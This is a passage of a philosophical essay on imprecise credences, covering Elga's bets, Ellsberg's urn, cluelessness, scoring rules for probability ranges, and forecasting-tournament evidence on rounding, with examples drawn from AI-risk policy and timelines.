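Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong. As Bradley later summarises their view, a theory is flawed if it requires choices that leave people worse off for certain, but not if it only permits them. A person who may decline both of Elga's bets may also accept both. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2015), Bradley and Steele similarly prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence to rules that require them to avoid it. Levi had already accepted that a person may use one probability function for one decision and a different one for the next. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall called anyone who would take neither side of a particular bet a coward, and replied that cowards may be rational.

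Elga admits that he has no argument for his premise beyond asking the reader to imagine someone who declines both bets. Chandler adds that the premise doesn't follow from the principle that one should never choose an option that is worse in every state, because the person never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. Still, Bradley and Steele's position is uncomfortable. The person knew that both bets were coming and what they were worth together, and "each refusal was permissible" is a poor explanation for passing up $5. But the natural advice to her is to consider the two bets together, which she can do without changing her credence in H. The argument is therefore an objection to making permissive choices one at a time, not to credal sets.

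An organisation that funds AI safety work can make the same mistake. Suppose one project does good if transformative AI arrives early and another does good if it arrives late, but each does some harm otherwise. A board with a wide range of credences about the timing might reject each project at separate meetings because it can't tell whether either is worthwhile, even though the two together would do good whenever AI arrives. A joint budget would avoid this without requiring the board to agree on a date.

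### Ellsberg's choices

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that no precise credence can explain. In Bradley's version, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each winning bet yields 1 unit of utility.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | ⅓ |
| II | Blue | 0 to ⅔ |
| III | Red or yellow | ⅓ to 1 |
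| IV | Blue or yellow | ⅔ |

Many people prefer I to II, and IV to III. Preferring I to II means treating red as more probable than blue. Preferring IV to III means treating "blue or yellow" as more probable than "red or yellow", and so blue as more probable than red. Γ-maximin recommends both choices because the lowest probability of winning is higher for I than for II (⅓ against 0) and higher for IV than for III (⅔ against ⅓). The permissive rules allow both choices but don't require them.

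The choices can't easily be explained as tie-breaking. If the urn held 30 red marbles and 61 blue or yellow ones, someone who considered blue and yellow equally likely would expect 30.5 blue marbles and so prefer to bet on blue, but Bradley thinks people would still prefer red after such small changes. He also cites psychological experiments that count against the tie-breaking explanation. The evidence is mixed, however, because Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found in 2012 that people avoid unknown chances less often than other researchers had claimed.

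These experiments show how people behave, but people can behave irrationally, so a separate argument is needed to show that the choices are rational. According to the *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019), a difference in what a person knows about two urns seems to justify a preference between them. A precise Bayesian can represent this as a difference in resilience, but resilience doesn't affect a single bet, so someone who gives red and blue ⅓ each is indifferent between I and II.

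Bradley uses the example against Moss, Rinard and Sud. He imagines a person making both choices in quick succession, with a separate draw for each. If she identifies with a member that makes blue less likely than red, I is better than II by that member, but III is also better than IV. So the feature of these theories that prevents her from declining both of Elga's bets also prevents her from making Ellsberg's choices. A defender could deny that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but Bradley points out that they are one of the usual reasons for adopting imprecise credences.

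The case for the choices also weakens if the person considers them together. Let b be the unknown proportion of blue marbles. Bets II and III have expected payoffs of b and 1 − b, which add up to 1 whatever b is. Bets I and IV have expected payoffs of ⅓ and ⅔, which also add up to 1. A person who cares only about expected payoff therefore has no reason to prefer I and IV as a pair. It may still be reasonable to avoid an unknown chance when no other bet offsets it. So Ellsberg's choices support, but don't establish, the view that rationality permits caution about a single bet, and they are poor evidence that a person should apply the same caution to each bet in a series.

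### Very large losses

The difference between the rules becomes extreme for catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000,000 units of utility and a precaution would prevent it entirely. The permissive rules require the precaution only if it sacrifices less utility than the expected loss under every member of the credal set, and forbid it only if it sacrifices more than the expected loss under every member. In between, they permit either taking the precaution or skipping it.

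| Probability of catastrophe | Cost below which permissive rules require the precaution | Costs for which they permit either choice | Most that Γ-maximin would have her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 50,000 | 50,000 to 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 to 0.1 | 1 | 1 to 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the lower probability is 0, a permissive rule never requires a precaution that costs anything, however terrible the catastrophe. A government could cite such a forecast to justify either doing nothing or spending heavily.

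Γ-maximin gives an answer in every row, but only by ignoring the lower probability. A forecaster whose range is 0 to 0.1 has to spend as much as someone certain that the probability is 0.1. Her choice depends on her upper probability, which for an event without precedent may be a guess about how pessimistic a reasonable person could be.

Γ-maximin can reject a precaution that might backfire. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 to 0.1 without a new regulation and 0.001 to 0.12 with it, because the regulation might drive research to less careful developers. Γ-maximin rejects the regulation even if it costs nothing, because the worst-case probability is 0.12 with it and 0.1 without it. If the regulation lowers the probability of catastrophe according to some members of the credal set and raises it according to others, the permissive rules allow either choice.

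One could compromise by giving weight to both the best case and the worst. With equal weights, the forecaster with a range of 0 to 0.1 would treat the catastrophe in the table as if its probability were 0.05. But she would have to justify the weights, and Elga's objection to the midpoint would apply to her.

### Cluelessness

Sometimes an action does more good than harm in expectation under some members of a credal set, but not under others. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a simple and a complex form of this problem. In the simple form, helping an old lady across the road could, through some chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator a century from now, but so could not helping her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. Greaves argues that we can treat such possibilities as equally likely, so they cancel out.

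Complex cluelessness arises when there are systematic reasons on both sides and no symmetry between them. Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The nets save lives, which may affect population growth and, through it, many other things for better or worse. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) quotes Greaves on what she calls the sceptical response, which is to estimate the total value of each option, including long-term effects, and choose the one with the highest expected value. She grants that this response "may in the end be the correct one".

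Andreas Mogensen thinks it is naive to summarise our uncertainty about a donation's effects in a precise value or a single distribution, because that uncertainty is too deep. In *Maximal Cluelessness* he combines imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions, with a decision rule called maximality. If the donation has higher expected value than the alternative under some functions in the set and lower under others, maximality permits either choice. He concludes that this threatens the way effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, rank causes.

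Trammell (2019) emphasises in *Simplifying cluelessness* that a wide spread of outcomes is not enough to make someone clueless. A person might think that an action could do anything from enormous harm to enormous good, yet assign it a precise expected value slightly above zero, and so know what to do. Lewis describes complex cluelessness as the fragility, or lack of resilience, of a credence. On that view, someone who is 52% confident that a policy helps, but expects to change her mind often, should act on the 52% if she has to decide now and investigate further if she can wait.

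Anthony DiGiovanni defended the imprecise view in 2025 with the example of a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to catch up, but it might also come too early to be useful or let less careful developers overtake those who obey it. Even after careful thought, a person may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe, and may not consider the two equally likely either. DiGiovanni claims only that this attitude can be rational, not that it is the right one to take.

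This attitude differs from a credence of 50% in how it responds to new evidence. Suppose her range for "a pause reduces the risk" is 0.4 to 0.7, and a pause that increases the risk does as much harm as a successful one does good. She then learns that an open letter calling for a pause has gained several thousand signatures. If this is 1.1 times as likely when a pause helps as when it doesn't, her range moves to between 0.42 and 0.72, and she still has no preference. Someone at exactly 0.5 would move to 0.52 and favour a pause. The imprecise forecaster would need evidence at least 1.5 times as likely when a pause helps before every credence in her range favoured one. Research that answers only the easier questions may therefore leave her undecided.

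One commenter in the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that such reasoning would also make people clueless about their own self-interest. The objection is fair, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of choosing a career. But the consequences for the person end when she dies, and she learns about some of them in time to change course, whereas the effects of a policy may continue for centuries after anyone can correct them.

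Others rely on Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. In a 2026 linkpost to that paper, Vasco Grilo dismisses an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another, on the grounds that it needs imprecise probabilities. Elga's paper doesn't justify that dismissal, because he has since conceded that his argument does not rule out Γ-maximin. A stronger objection to the argument about altruists is that its conclusion depends on the decision rule as well as on the credences. Γ-maximin would usually rank the options in Mogensen's example, though the ranking would depend on the most pessimistic member of the set.

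### Does acting require a best guess?

A government must either pause AI development or let it continue, so it cannot avoid choosing. Many people conclude that a decision-maker needs a precise best guess. If forced to bet on whether a pause reduces the risk, she would give some answer, and it seems wasteful to ignore it.

As with the two job offers, having to choose doesn't prove that she ranks one option higher. DiGiovanni denies that a number she gives under pressure describes her beliefs better than the range does. When several options are permissible given their total consequences, she can choose between them for other reasons, such as a duty to relieve suffering that is happening now.

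Past results can't easily settle whether precise or imprecise believers act better. According to *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the two generally behave alike in the long run, after further evidence of the same type has stopped making much difference. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no such long run. And if we score decisions by their expected utility, we have to choose a probability function, which is what the two sides disagree about.

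A best guess makes choices consistent across a series of decisions, as Elga's bets illustrate, and lets small pieces of evidence count. Without one, a duty to relieve present suffering may settle whether to buy bed nets, but it doesn't help with a pause that is meant only to prevent a future catastrophe and might make one more likely. A person with imprecise credences who has to vote on a pause can use Γ-maximin and rely on her most pessimistic probabilities, or narrow her range by a judgement that goes beyond her evidence. If she does neither, she has to accept that either vote is permissible given her view of the risks.

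## Whether imprecise forecasts can be scored

In a forecasting tournament, the organiser collects a probability for each question and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Several theorems show that, under fairly mild assumptions, we can't score ranges of probabilities as well as we score single probabilities. If we could, we could compare precise and imprecise forecasters by their records.

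### Scores that reward an honest number

The Brier score gives a forecast of probability x a loss of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. Under the logarithmic score, the loss is −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the lowest loss when she reports the credence she actually holds, and a higher loss from any other report. To see that the Brier score has this property, let p be her credence and x her report:

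expected loss = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on her report, and the first is zero only if x = p. If her credence is 0.4 and she reports 0.5, she adds 0.01 to her expected loss.

Some natural scores fail this test. Suppose the loss for a report of x is its distance from the truth, which is 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. A forecaster with a credence of 0.4 expects to lose 0.48 if she reports 0.4 and only 0.40 if she reports 0, so she does better by exaggerating.

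The term p(1 − p) is the loss a forecaster expects even when reporting honestly, and it is largest for a credence of ½. Scores therefore depend partly on how hard the questions are. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* (2013) notes that a disease without clear-cut symptoms leads to many probabilities near 0.5, and so to a poor score.

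Two strictly proper scores can still differ greatly in how they penalize forecasts of rare events. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier losses are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic losses are 4.6 and 6.9. De Finetti used the Brier score in his accuracy argument for the rules of probability. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane) gives conditions under which the argument also works with other strictly proper scores.

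### Three ways to score a range

The simplest way to score a range is to turn it into a number first, as *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* does before applying the Brier score. But if we use the midpoint, "20% to 60%", "30% to 50%" and "exactly 40%" all get the same score, so a forecaster has no incentive to report the one she believes.

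To treat them differently, we need a separate loss for the range. We can write it as a pair, with the loss if the proposition is true followed by the loss if it is false. An exact forecast of 40% gets (0.36, 0.16). A score for "20% to 60%" might give any of these pairs:

| Loss pair for "20% to 60%" | Compared with exactly 40% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.20) | Worse in both cases | Reporting the range never makes sense |
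| (0.36, 0.16) | The same in both cases | The score gives no reason to prefer either report |
| (0.30, 0.10) | Better in both cases | Reporting exactly 40% never makes sense |

In the bottom row, even someone who knows the chance is exactly 40% would do better to claim the range. An exact credence of 40% would be dominated, meaning that an alternative is more accurate whatever the truth is.

A range could also do better than an exact forecast of 40% in one case and worse in the other. Losses of (0.30, 0.25) are an example, but an exact forecast of 48% gets (0.27, 0.23), which is better in both cases. In general, the square roots of an exact forecast's two Brier losses add up to 1. If the square roots for a range add up to more than 1, some exact forecast beats it in both cases. If they add up to less than 1, the range beats some exact forecast in both cases, and if they add up to exactly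 1, it ties with one. Adding a penalty or bonus for width to the midpoint's score therefore doesn't help, because a penalty makes the range do worse than the midpoint in both cases (the top row) and a bonus makes it do better in both (the bottom row).

### The impossibility theorems

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for interval forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences* (2016), generalise the result and show that six assumptions can't all be true:

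- A belief state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and every interval is a possible belief state.
- A single number measures how inaccurate a belief state is.
- That number depends only on the belief state and on whether the proposition is true.
- Similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.
- If one state is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, anyone who considers the second rational also considers the first rational.
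- A rational person considers only her own belief state rational. (They call this strict immodesty.)

Suppose two different states, A and B, have the same loss if the proposition is true. One of them, say A, must be at least as accurate as the other if the proposition is false, so A is at least as accurate in both cases. By the fifth assumption, a person in state B must then consider A rational, which strict immodesty forbids. So no two states can have the same loss if the proposition is true.

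An interval has two endpoints, so the possible intervals fill a triangle, while the possible losses lie on a line. No continuous function can assign every point of the triangle a different point on the line, because removing one point from the middle of a line splits it in two, while removing a few points from inside a triangle leaves it connected.

Giving up continuity doesn't help much. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the score would then have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite losses doesn't help either. They instead give up strict immodesty and require only that a rational person consider her own state one of the rational ones. They keep most of the other assumptions and add some about closeness to the truth, such as that one state is more accurate than another if all its credences are closer to the truth. Together, these assumptions imply that every imprecise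 state has exactly the same accuracy as some precise credence within its range, as in the middle row of the table.

They don't think this is a problem for imprecise credences, because they think a range reflects the quality of the evidence, which is different from accuracy. In their example, Alison, a historian, knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Bill's belief is as accurate as Alison's but has much worse support.

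Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar result without assuming strict immodesty. Her example is a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. She assumes that accuracy is a number from 0 to 1, and that the measure also applies to precise credences and is continuous for them. She also assumes that no set of probability functions is dominated, even by a state that is more accurate in one case and equally accurate in the other.

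For any imprecise state, continuity implies that some precise credence is equally accurate if the coin lands heads. If the two differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one would dominate the other, so they must be equally accurate there too. Schoenfield concludes that caring about accuracy can never require the imprecise state. This is a serious difficulty for Joyce, who holds both that weak evidence requires a range of credences and that rules of evidence exist only to serve accuracy.

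She also considers measures of accuracy that aren't numbers. In the coin example, the person's range is 0.05 to 0.95 for both heads and tails. The person is therefore equally accurate whichever way the coin lands, because the true proposition and the false one have the same range in either case. This also holds for someone with a credence of exactly 0.5. If the imprecise state were more accurate than a credence of 0.5 in one case, it would be more accurate in both, which the ban on domination rules out.

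The same reasoning shows that 0.5 is never more accurate than the range. If we can't require a credal state when some alternative is never less accurate, we can't require a credence of 0.5 even for a coin known to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who derives all rational requirements from accuracy, and who wants credences to match known chances, must deny that imprecise credences are permitted. But one could just as well conclude, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler do, that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters.

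Schoenfield also doubts her earlier view that a range suits people with limited ability to calculate, because the range's end points are too exact. Such people may still lack precise credences, but instead of their having a range, it may be indeterminate what attitude they have.

Her proofs cover only a proposition and its negation. Berger and Das point out in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* that a person usually also has opinions about the coin's bias. The coin may be fair or biased and may land heads or tails, which gives four possibilities. Two belief states could be equally accurate if a fair coin lands heads and differ in accuracy in the other three cases, without either dominating the other.

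They close this gap by assuming that the accuracy of a whole belief state depends only on the accuracy of its ranges for the separate propositions. Under this assumption, every imprecise state has an equally accurate precise counterpart. They also show that precise states dominate many of the imprecise states that defenders consider rational.

The three periods from the section on Walley show how this can happen. The ranges were 0.1 to 0.4, 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.8. If we score each range by its midpoint, the forecaster gets the same score as someone with credences of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50. These add up to 1.15 instead of 1, so credences that obey the rules of probability can score better. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, which lowers the total Brier loss by 0.0075 whichever period turns out to be right.

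A defender of credal sets can reject the assumption that only the separate ranges matter, because the ranges leave out the forecaster's comparison of the first two periods. But the defender would then need another way to measure the accuracy of a whole credal set. Berger and Das consider three ways of giving up one or more of their assumptions and argue that none can easily succeed.

### Other ways to evaluate a range

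Joyce rejects the assumption that a single number measures the inaccuracy of an imprecise state. One could instead use the set of losses for all the credences in the range. Under the Brier score, "20% to 60%" gets losses from 0.16 to 0.64 if the proposition is true and from 0.04 to 0.36 if it is false. An exact forecast of 40% falls inside both ranges, so neither forecast is clearly better. This approach avoids the theorem, but an organiser couldn't use it to decide whom to pay. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add that Joyce's existing accuracy arguments for the rules of probability depend on measuring accuracy in numbers.

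Jason Konek keeps numerical scores but lets them depend on a person's attitude to error. His recent work starts from bets, as Walley's does, and distinguishes two mistakes: judging a losing bet desirable, and failing to judge a winning bet desirable. Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 trades at $45. A forecaster with a probability range of 20% to 60% neither buys nor sells, so she never makes the first mistake but always makes the second. A forecaster at exactly 50% buys the ticket. She makes no mistake if transformative AI arrives, but makes both if it doesn't, because she buys a losing ticket and misses the chance to sell it.

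Someone who cares much more about the first mistake than the second has a reason to prefer the range. Konek has argued that when evidence is unspecific, some rules that weigh the worst expected result against the best one favour imprecise credences, given suitable scores. Schoenfield objects that his scores break her rule against domination, because they sometimes make a precise and an imprecise state equally accurate if a coin lands heads but not if it lands tails. If the right score depends on each forecaster's attitude to error, a tournament organiser also has no common score for ranking forecasters. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) places Konek's work in a line of argument that treats the lack of a Brier-like score for imprecise forecasts as inherent to imprecision.

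We can also check ranges for calibration. A forecaster who gives exact probabilities is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the events to which she gives a 40% probability happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends this to ranges by requiring the number of events that happen to be between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster gives "20% to 60%" to each of ten events, she is calibrated if between two and six of them happen.

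Someone who always answers "0% to 100%" passes this test automatically. A forecaster who is badly wrong can also pass. Suppose she gives probabilities of 0 to 0.2 to five events, all of which happen, and 0.8 to 1 to five others, none of which do. Her lower probabilities add up to 4 and her upper probabilities to 6. Five events happened, which is between the two sums, so she counts as calibrated over the ten questions. Testing the two groups separately reveals her errors, but the person who answers "0% to 100%" still passes. An exact forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative, by giving every event the average frequency, but a proper score favours a calibrated colleague who can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

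In 2024, Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson studied how scores relate to calibration, evaluating a forecast relative to a model of the data and to the decisions people will base on it. According to Singh and colleagues, Fröhlich and Williamson found that the link between proper scores and calibration, which holds for exact forecasts, can fail for imprecise ones. Their score assumes that people act on the worst case. It is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster can't gain by misreporting, but some false reports may score as well as the truth.

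Singh and colleagues get a strictly proper score by having the decision-maker first tell the forecaster how she will turn a range into a decision. The forecaster can then evaluate a report in the same way, and a randomized score can reward reporting the true range. If the decision-maker doesn't reveal her method, the impossibility result still applies.

A simplified version shows why randomness helps. A decision-maker announces that she will act on a weighted average of the two end points and pay the forecaster according to that average's Brier score. With equal weights, "20% to 60%" and "30% to 50%" both become 40%, so a forecaster who believes the first has no reason to report it over the second. Suppose instead that the decision-maker will toss a coin after the report to decide whether the upper end point gets a weight of ¼ or ¾. A forecaster who evaluates her prospects with whichever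 weight comes up wants the average to be 30% if the weight is ¼ and 50% if it is ¾, and only "20% to 60%" gives both.

The method elicits a range only if the forecaster has already agreed to resolve that range with the decision-maker's weights. If she instead uses Γ-maximin and considers only her own worst expected loss, she will report exactly 50%, because that fixes her loss at 0.25 whatever happens.

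### What a tournament finds out

Forecasters in an ordinary tournament must report one number, so an imprecise forecaster has to choose one. If her credence in a proposition ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, her expected Brier loss for a report x is p(1 − 2x) + x², where p can be any value in that range. If she reports 0.4, her worst expected loss is 0.28, at p = 0.6. If she reports 0.5, her expected loss is 0.25 for every p, and no other report has a lower worst case. So under Γ-maximin she reports 0.5, even though the midpoint of her range is 0.4. Under the permissive rules she may report any number in her range, because each minimizes expected loss under some member of her credal set.

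| Credence | Report under Γ-maximin | Reports that the permissive rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

An organiser who receives an answer of 50% can't tell which of the first three forecasters sent it. A tournament that pays by a proper score gets a number from everyone, so the fact that people give point answers doesn't show that their credences are precise. Nor does it help if a forecaster gives 37% and not 40%, since an imprecise believer may have chosen 37% from a range. (Experiments on rounding can show whether such detail makes forecasts more accurate, but that is a different question.)

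A proper score reveals a credence only if the forecaster already has a precise one and wants to minimise her expected loss. Her answers to several questions, taken together, can give some evidence of whether her credences are precise. The forecaster with three periods would report 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 under Γ-maximin if she considered each question separately, which add up to 1.4. But a careless forecaster with a precise credence in each period might give the same answers, and an imprecise forecaster who considered the questions together could make hers add up to 1.

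## What forecasting experiments show about exact numbers and ranges

Researchers can use a forecaster's tournament answers to test whether "37%" contains more information than "about 40%" or "unlikely", but not whether her credences are precise. The largest such test uses data from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

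### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use this story to introduce a common defence of vague language, that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions to mean anything. Official guidelines for US intelligence analysts use seven phrases to cover the whole scale of probability.

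To test that defence, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, which stand for low, moderate and high confidence, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. Two bins stand for expressions like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The researchers then compared each question's Brier scores before and after rounding.

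| Forecasters | Average Brier loss | Rise with seven equal bins | Rise with three bins | Rise with two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their losses were often close to zero. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, her loss is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast into one of seven equal bins changes it to 7.1% and raises her loss to 0.0051, nearly thirteen times as much but still tiny. Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The superforecasters' median loss rose by 10.2% with seven equal bins and by 141.7% with two.

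Across all forecasters, rounding to seven bins raises Brier loss by about as much as one would expect from simple arithmetic. Moving a calibrated forecaster's forecast by a distance d adds d² to her expected Brier loss. When forecasts are spread evenly across a bin of width w, rounding them to its midpoint adds w²/12 on average, or 0.0017 for seven equal bins. That is 1.1% of 0.153, close to the median rise of 1.2% that Friedman and colleagues found.

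How much accuracy rounding removed also depended on how extreme the forecast was. Superforecasters lost accuracy in all seven bins, from 1.8% on average around even chances to 85.8% in the lowest and highest bins. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved accuracy at the median, by 0.5% on the Brier score and 7.5% on the logarithmic score. A likely reason is overconfidence. If someone gives a 1% chance to events that happen 5% of the time, rounding the forecast to 7% brings it closer to the true frequency.

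Time horizon made less difference. Friedman and colleagues set aside the easiest forecasts, which were within five points of certainty and less than two weeks from the closing date, and split the rest into three groups by time horizon. Their findings were generally consistent across the groups. A question's region and topic predicted little, although individual questions varied. On 42% of questions, the median loss from rounding was still detectable with seven bins. The average superforecaster could make use of about 11 bins. People who had an hour's training in probability or worked in teams could make finer distinctions than others, but education and numeracy made no clear difference.

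### What rounding does not test

Rounding a forecaster's numbers doesn't test whether she has a credal set. Suppose an imprecise forecaster always reports the midpoint of her range. Her ranges for two events are 27% to 47% and 33% to 53%, so she reports 37% and 43%. If events of the second kind happen more often, rounding both answers to 40% loses information, even though she never had a precise credence in either. Conversely, a forecaster may have a precise credence that is too erratic for its last digit to be useful.

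A bin also differs from a credal set. Friedman and colleagues justify using a bin's midpoint on the grounds that it is the expected value of a probability equally likely to lie anywhere in the bin. This requires weighting the probabilities in the bin, and a credal set has no weights.

The results count against Levi's reason for declining to name a number, which was that any number would be arbitrary given the evidence. If the numbers within a bin were arbitrary, events given 40% would happen no more often than events given 30%, and a calibrated forecaster would lose no accuracy by merging them. But on geopolitical questions, merging reduced accuracy even for untrained people working alone. So a forecaster's exact number may reflect something she knows even when it feels arbitrary to her.

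### From 76 days to events without precedent

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that many people doubt whether a unique event can have a probability at all. The forecasting tournament partly answers this doubt. Russia's 2012 presidential election happened only once, yet forecasters could still say something informative about it and events like it, so an event's uniqueness does not by itself make fine distinctions between probabilities worthless.

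But those forecasters had earlier elections and earlier nuclear tests to compare with, and they learned the answers within months. On average, they made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. The end of 2035 is more than forty times as far away. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how precision relates to accuracy over several years.

Having many comparable questions also makes it easier to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 380 independent disasters a probability of 1%, and another gives each of them 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, that is strong evidence for the second forecaster, whose forecasts gave this result a probability of 68%, compared with 2% for the first. With a single disaster, which is closer to the case of an AI catastrophe, the forecasters give its absence probabilities of 99% and 99.9%,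 so if it doesn't happen, that is almost no evidence of which forecaster was better.

Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. This agrees with the superforecasters' results in the lowest bin, but not with the median result for forecasters as a whole. A forecaster with no record on rare events therefore can't cite the tournament to show that her 1% is better than 7%. The difference would matter to anyone acting on her forecast, since preventing a catastrophe is worth seven times as much at 7% as at 1%.

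### Lewis's case for exact but fragile numbers

People often round a guess to avoid sounding more confident than they are. Gregory Lewis thinks they should keep the exact number and state its resilience separately. Instead of calling a famine in South Sudan this year "pretty unlikely", a forecaster might say "12%, but with another five hours of work I'd expect to move by six points". Or she might give a 95% interval, such as 0 to 45%, for the median superforecaster's estimate.

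Rounding loses information, and the error carries over into later calculations. If the value of a famine-prevention programme is proportional to the chance of a famine, rounding 12% down to 10% lowers the estimated value by a sixth.

Lewis considers the objection that only superforecasters' last digits carry information, because rounding other people's forecasts to the nearest 10% causes no statistically significant loss. He answers that rounding probably does cause a loss, but one too small to detect. This fits the arithmetic, since rounding a calibrated forecaster's numbers to the nearest ten points adds only about 0.0008 to the expected loss. Even an unreliable digit can bring a forecast closer to the truth on average, as when someone hesitates between 10% and 15%, finds 10% more likely and says 12%. But Lewis goes too far in claiming that rounding should never reliably help. At the median,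 it did improve most forecasters' extreme numbers, although correcting their overconfidence directly would keep more of the information.

The other reply is that the gain from not rounding is too small to matter. Lewis answers that if a decision depends on whether the figure is 10% or 12%, the figure deserves more work. If there is no time for that, the unrounded figure is still slightly better in expectation.

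In the online discussion of Lewis's argument, several people worried that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will probably take the speaker for an expert, because people don't usually give such figures without good data. Lewis replied that people anchor on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the more accurate one, but he accepted that rounding may sometimes communicate better. Another commenter pointed out that someone who builds a model from other people's estimates may copy the 12% and leave out the statement of resilience, whereas a range is harder to ignore. This seems to me the stronger practical objection, since forecasts about AI are often passed along by several people.

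Ranges are also ambiguous. One participant uses "30–50%" to mean an 80% interval around the credence they would reach after longer thought, which is compatible with having an exact credence now. Another said that precise probabilities can't be justified at all, because there is no reason to choose 12% over 11% or 13%. Averaging several models doesn't solve this, because the weights also need to be justified, and so on until one reaches an assumption with no further support. Someone who takes this view can't use Lewis's format, because they have no best guess whose resilience they could state.

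For distant events, however, his format lets forecasters get some feedback years before the outcome, which neither a bare number nor a credal set does. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by the end of 2035 a probability of 40% and expects a week's work to change her estimate by ten points. She can do the work and see how far her estimate moves, although this doesn't test the 40% itself.

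### How readers take words and ranges

Readers can misunderstand an accurate forecast. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues studied how people interpret the verbal probabilities used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The panel defines "very likely", for example, as a probability of at least 90%. Readers tended to interpret such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but less so when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

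Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence, and only the sentence made a statistically significant difference.

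Pooling four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.21 with the verbal warning. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they didn't trust it significantly less.

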